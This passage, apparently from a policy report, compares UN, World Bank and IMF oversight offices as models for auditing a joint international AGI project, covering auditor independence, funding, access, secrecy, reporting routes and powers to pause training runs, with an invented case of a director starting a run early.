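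The head should therefore never work for the project, its contractors or their main suppliers, and should own no shares in them. Neither OIOS nor the IEO has a bar this wide. A two-year bar would only postpone a well-paid job with one of them. The head could still move to a university, a regulator or a non-profit research group.

A lifetime bar on working in the industry would shrink the field of candidates. People with both audit and AI experience are already rare, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, and few would give up the industry for life. The head of the office may accept the bar if the pay is good, but her staff would need a shorter cooling-off period instead.

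### Money and computing time

The Bank's Audit Committee reviews the internal audit department's budget and recommends it to the Board, but it only advises on INT's work programme. At the UN, the draft that became the 1994 resolution had OIOS submit its budget to the Secretary-General, who must take the office's independence into account when proposing a budget to the Assembly (United Nations). The office was still affected by the 2025 cuts. The IEO prepares its budget outside management's process, but its spending is subject to the Fund's controls.

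The IEO's method suits a joint project best, but it doesn't settle how much money to ask for. In 2015 the IEO had 11 staff and 0.5 per cent of the IMF's budget, while the World Bank's evaluators had 1.2 per cent of the Bank's budget, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Guide to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office* (2015). If a project spent €30–35 billion over three years, as the planners of the European laboratory propose, the IEO's share would be about €50–58 million a year and the Bank evaluators' share about €120–140 million.

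A fixed share of the project's budget would stop the director from cutting the office's funding, even when the office had more than it needed. Since most of the project's money would go to chips and electricity, the office might have plenty of money but too little computing power to test a model. The treaty could also reserve computing time for it, perhaps 1 per cent of the total. Some of those chips would sit idle between tests, which engineers would resent.

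### Cleared staff and direct access to records

OIOS found during the Oil-for-Food Programme that a right of access needs practical support. Auditors could live near each data centre so that they don't have to apply to visit, and the computers could automatically send them copies of the training logs. To hide a training run, a director would then have to tamper with the logging system rather than just delay replies to the auditors.

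Each auditor with access to the model weights is another person who could steal them. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping a permanent chief auditor inside the organization and bringing in outside specialists for particular audits, with the most sensitive material open only to the permanent staff. Auditors can also work in isolated rooms or under limits on how much they may retrieve. OpenAI once gave the evaluators at Apollo Research access, limited in time and volume, to the written reasoning of two of its models. With these restrictions, an outside specialist may have to rely on the permanent staff's account of something important. When auditors cannot see the evidence, Gomez and colleagues want them to state that they can give only limited assurance.

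The staff's nationalities would cause trouble too, as they have at OIOS. A cap on each member's share of the staff, say a fifth, would reassure smaller members but might exclude good American candidates, since several of the leading AI companies are American.

### A route to governments that bypasses the director

OIOS reports to the General Assembly through the Secretary-General, while the Bank's Audit Committee can meet INT's staff in closed session, with its chair deciding who attends. The IMF has a better rule than either, under which the head of the IEO may consult Executive Directors individually or in groups, but any information she gives one of them must be available to the others. In a joint project, this rule would stop the largest member from getting private briefings. But it would also stop the head of the office from privately discussing a suspicion with one trusted government,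 and sharing information with more governments would lead to more leaks.

Urgent warnings need a faster channel. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a paper about a project run by the US government, suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A joint project would have to deliver the warning to every member at once.

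### A worked case: the run that started early

Suppose the project's rules forbid any large training run until a safety review is complete. The director fears that a rival is about to overtake the project, so he starts a 90-day run six weeks before the review is due to finish. On day 10 an auditor compares the electricity records with the list of completed reviews and finds a run with no completed review. The scenario is invented, but the powers of each office come from the real rules.

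AI companies already have comparable safety checks. Before its Astra model could be used more widely inside the company, OpenAI required an evaluation of whether the model behaved as intended (OpenAI's *AI policy window*). In August 2026 it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In both cases OpenAI set its own rule and decided whether it had complied.

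| Type of office | Governments learn by the quickest route | Governments learn by the ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| UN | About day 47 | In the next annual report, up to a year later |
| Bank | About day 57 on average, and only those on the audit committee | In a half-yearly report, if the office includes it |
| IMF | Day 13 | About 18 months later |

In an office of the UN type, the head is well protected, but her findings go first to the manager in charge of training, on day 12. If he refuses to stop, the decision passes to the director, who gave the order. If the manager takes two weeks to reply, the director takes one, and a special report takes two more to pass through the director's office, it reaches the members on day 47. By then the safety review has been finished for five days, and just over half of the run is complete. The members can still act if the review found something alarming,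 but they would depend on the head's willingness to send a special report. In the Oil-for-Food case, OIOS dropped its plan to inform the Security Council after a refusal from above.

An office modeled on the World Bank's INT might decide that a missing safety review is outside its remit, because INT investigates fraud and corruption. If the head of the office takes the case, she will probably tell the director first, because he is her superior. She can also raise it with the audit committee in closed session. If the committee meets every three months, she will wait about 45 days on average, and in the worst case the training run will be over before it meets. The director could try to remove her in the meantime, but he would have to explain his grounds to the committee, which might alert it to the case sooner.

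A Bank-type office would do much better if a contractor had started the run without the director's approval. It could use inspection rights written into the contract, and a separate body could suspend the company. The threat of suspension would be weak, however, if only one or two companies in the world could do the work.

**IMF type.** The head of the office could tell every member's representative on day 13, sooner than under either of the other types. But a training run is operational, so the rule against interfering with operations would apply. A cautious head would save the matter for an evaluation, which would take about 18 months. If a "zone of privacy" like the Fund's covered the director's messages explaining why he went ahead, her evaluators might never read them. If she did warn the members and they sided with the director, they could dismiss her the same day.

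A purpose-built office could combine the UN's protection against dismissal with the IMF's direct line to governments. It could also have the power, which none of the three offices has, to stop a run until the members vote. On day 10 the auditor's notice would go to the director and all the members, who would have to vote within three days. The project would lose three days out of 90 if they let the run resume, or 32 if they preferred to wait for the review. The director could still argue that the rival justified the risk, but he would have to persuade the governments that would share that risk.

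### Can one powerful member take the office over?

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that senior management can capture internal auditors even inside a single company. A government that hosts the data centres and the contractor has more ways to capture an oversight office. The voting rules would keep that government from choosing or dismissing the office's head on its own, but its police could still block the office's staff from entering a site.

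The other members could at least make sure they found out if the office was obstructed. The UN General Assembly requires OIOS to describe any impairment of its independence in its annual reports. In an AGI project, auditors at each site could confirm every day that they had full access, and a missed confirmation would automatically trigger a notice to all the members. They would then know something was wrong, even if nobody could tell them what.

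A dominant member might accept an oversight office because it needed its partners' money or chip-making equipment, and because without the office it too would have to rely on the contractor's word. If it needed neither its partners nor the office's information, no oversight office would restrain it.

### Can secrecy empty the reports?

The head of OIOS may withhold a report for reasons that include confidentiality (OIOS), and in an AGI project that reason would apply to almost every report. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful limit, which is to classify the content of a record but never its existence. Anything withheld would need a stated reason and period.

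For audits, this could mean that cleared representatives of every member read the full report, while the public sees a list giving each audit's date, general subject and seriousness, and whether management accepted it. Parliaments could then ask why a critical finding had been open for six months, without being told how the model works. OIOS already publishes report titles, which is a precedent for the public list.

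Rivals can also read a public list. Several critical findings in one month would reveal that the project was in difficulty, and perhaps that it had started a large run. Publishing the list some months late would reduce this risk, but legislators would then see it too late to influence the decision. Secrecy would still make the office much weaker for everyone outside the small group with clearances, and voters would have to trust their governments' representatives more than they do at the UN.

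### Does an audit come too late?

Gomez and colleagues think a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, could take six to eight weeks. That is 38 to 51 per cent of the 110 days between major releases. A full evaluation on the IMF's timetable would span several generations of models.

When auditors should start depends on what they are checking. A computer can confirm in seconds that a training run has a completed safety review, but judging the review's quality may take weeks, so auditors would have to start while the review was still under way. This would make them somewhat less independent, because they might later have to criticise work they had watched and failed to question. Slower evaluations could still help members judge whether the limit on the size of training runs was right, or whether last year's tests predicted how the models later behaved.

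Members could also ask the project to publish two numbers that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, the time it takes to build a system and the time it takes to check one. If building took less time than checking, governments would know that the auditors were falling behind.

### What if the auditor can only report?

For Rosenbacke and colleagues, control requires someone who can stop the system while doing so can still make a difference, so warning, auditing and publishing do not count. By that definition, OIOS and the IEO do not exercise control. INT comes closer, but only because other bodies can act on its evidence and exclude a firm.

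An auditor with a veto over every training run would in effect approve each run she did not block. She would be partly responsible if one later failed, which would give her a reason to play down what went wrong. The World Bank avoids this conflict by separating investigators from those who decide. In a joint project, the auditor's notice could trigger a short pause, after which the members would decide what to do. None of the three offices has tested this combination.

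*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that any member of the technical staff could halt a run through one designated colleague. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, ending with the project's board. The board would also have to approve each stage by a supermajority, beginning before training starts. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, is a precedent with weaker powers. The Department of Energy must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them.

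Pauses cause delays, and someone working for a rival could abuse them. Four unfounded pauses of three days each would delay a 90-day run by 12 days, or 13 per cent. That would matter in a race, but it is small compared with the harm a dangerous model could do. The members should also rehearse the procedure because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, the ability to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

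If the director ignored an order to pause, the member states' last resort would be to dismiss him. Under a unanimity rule like ITER's, a single government could block the dismissal, so a joint AGI project would need a lower voting threshold.
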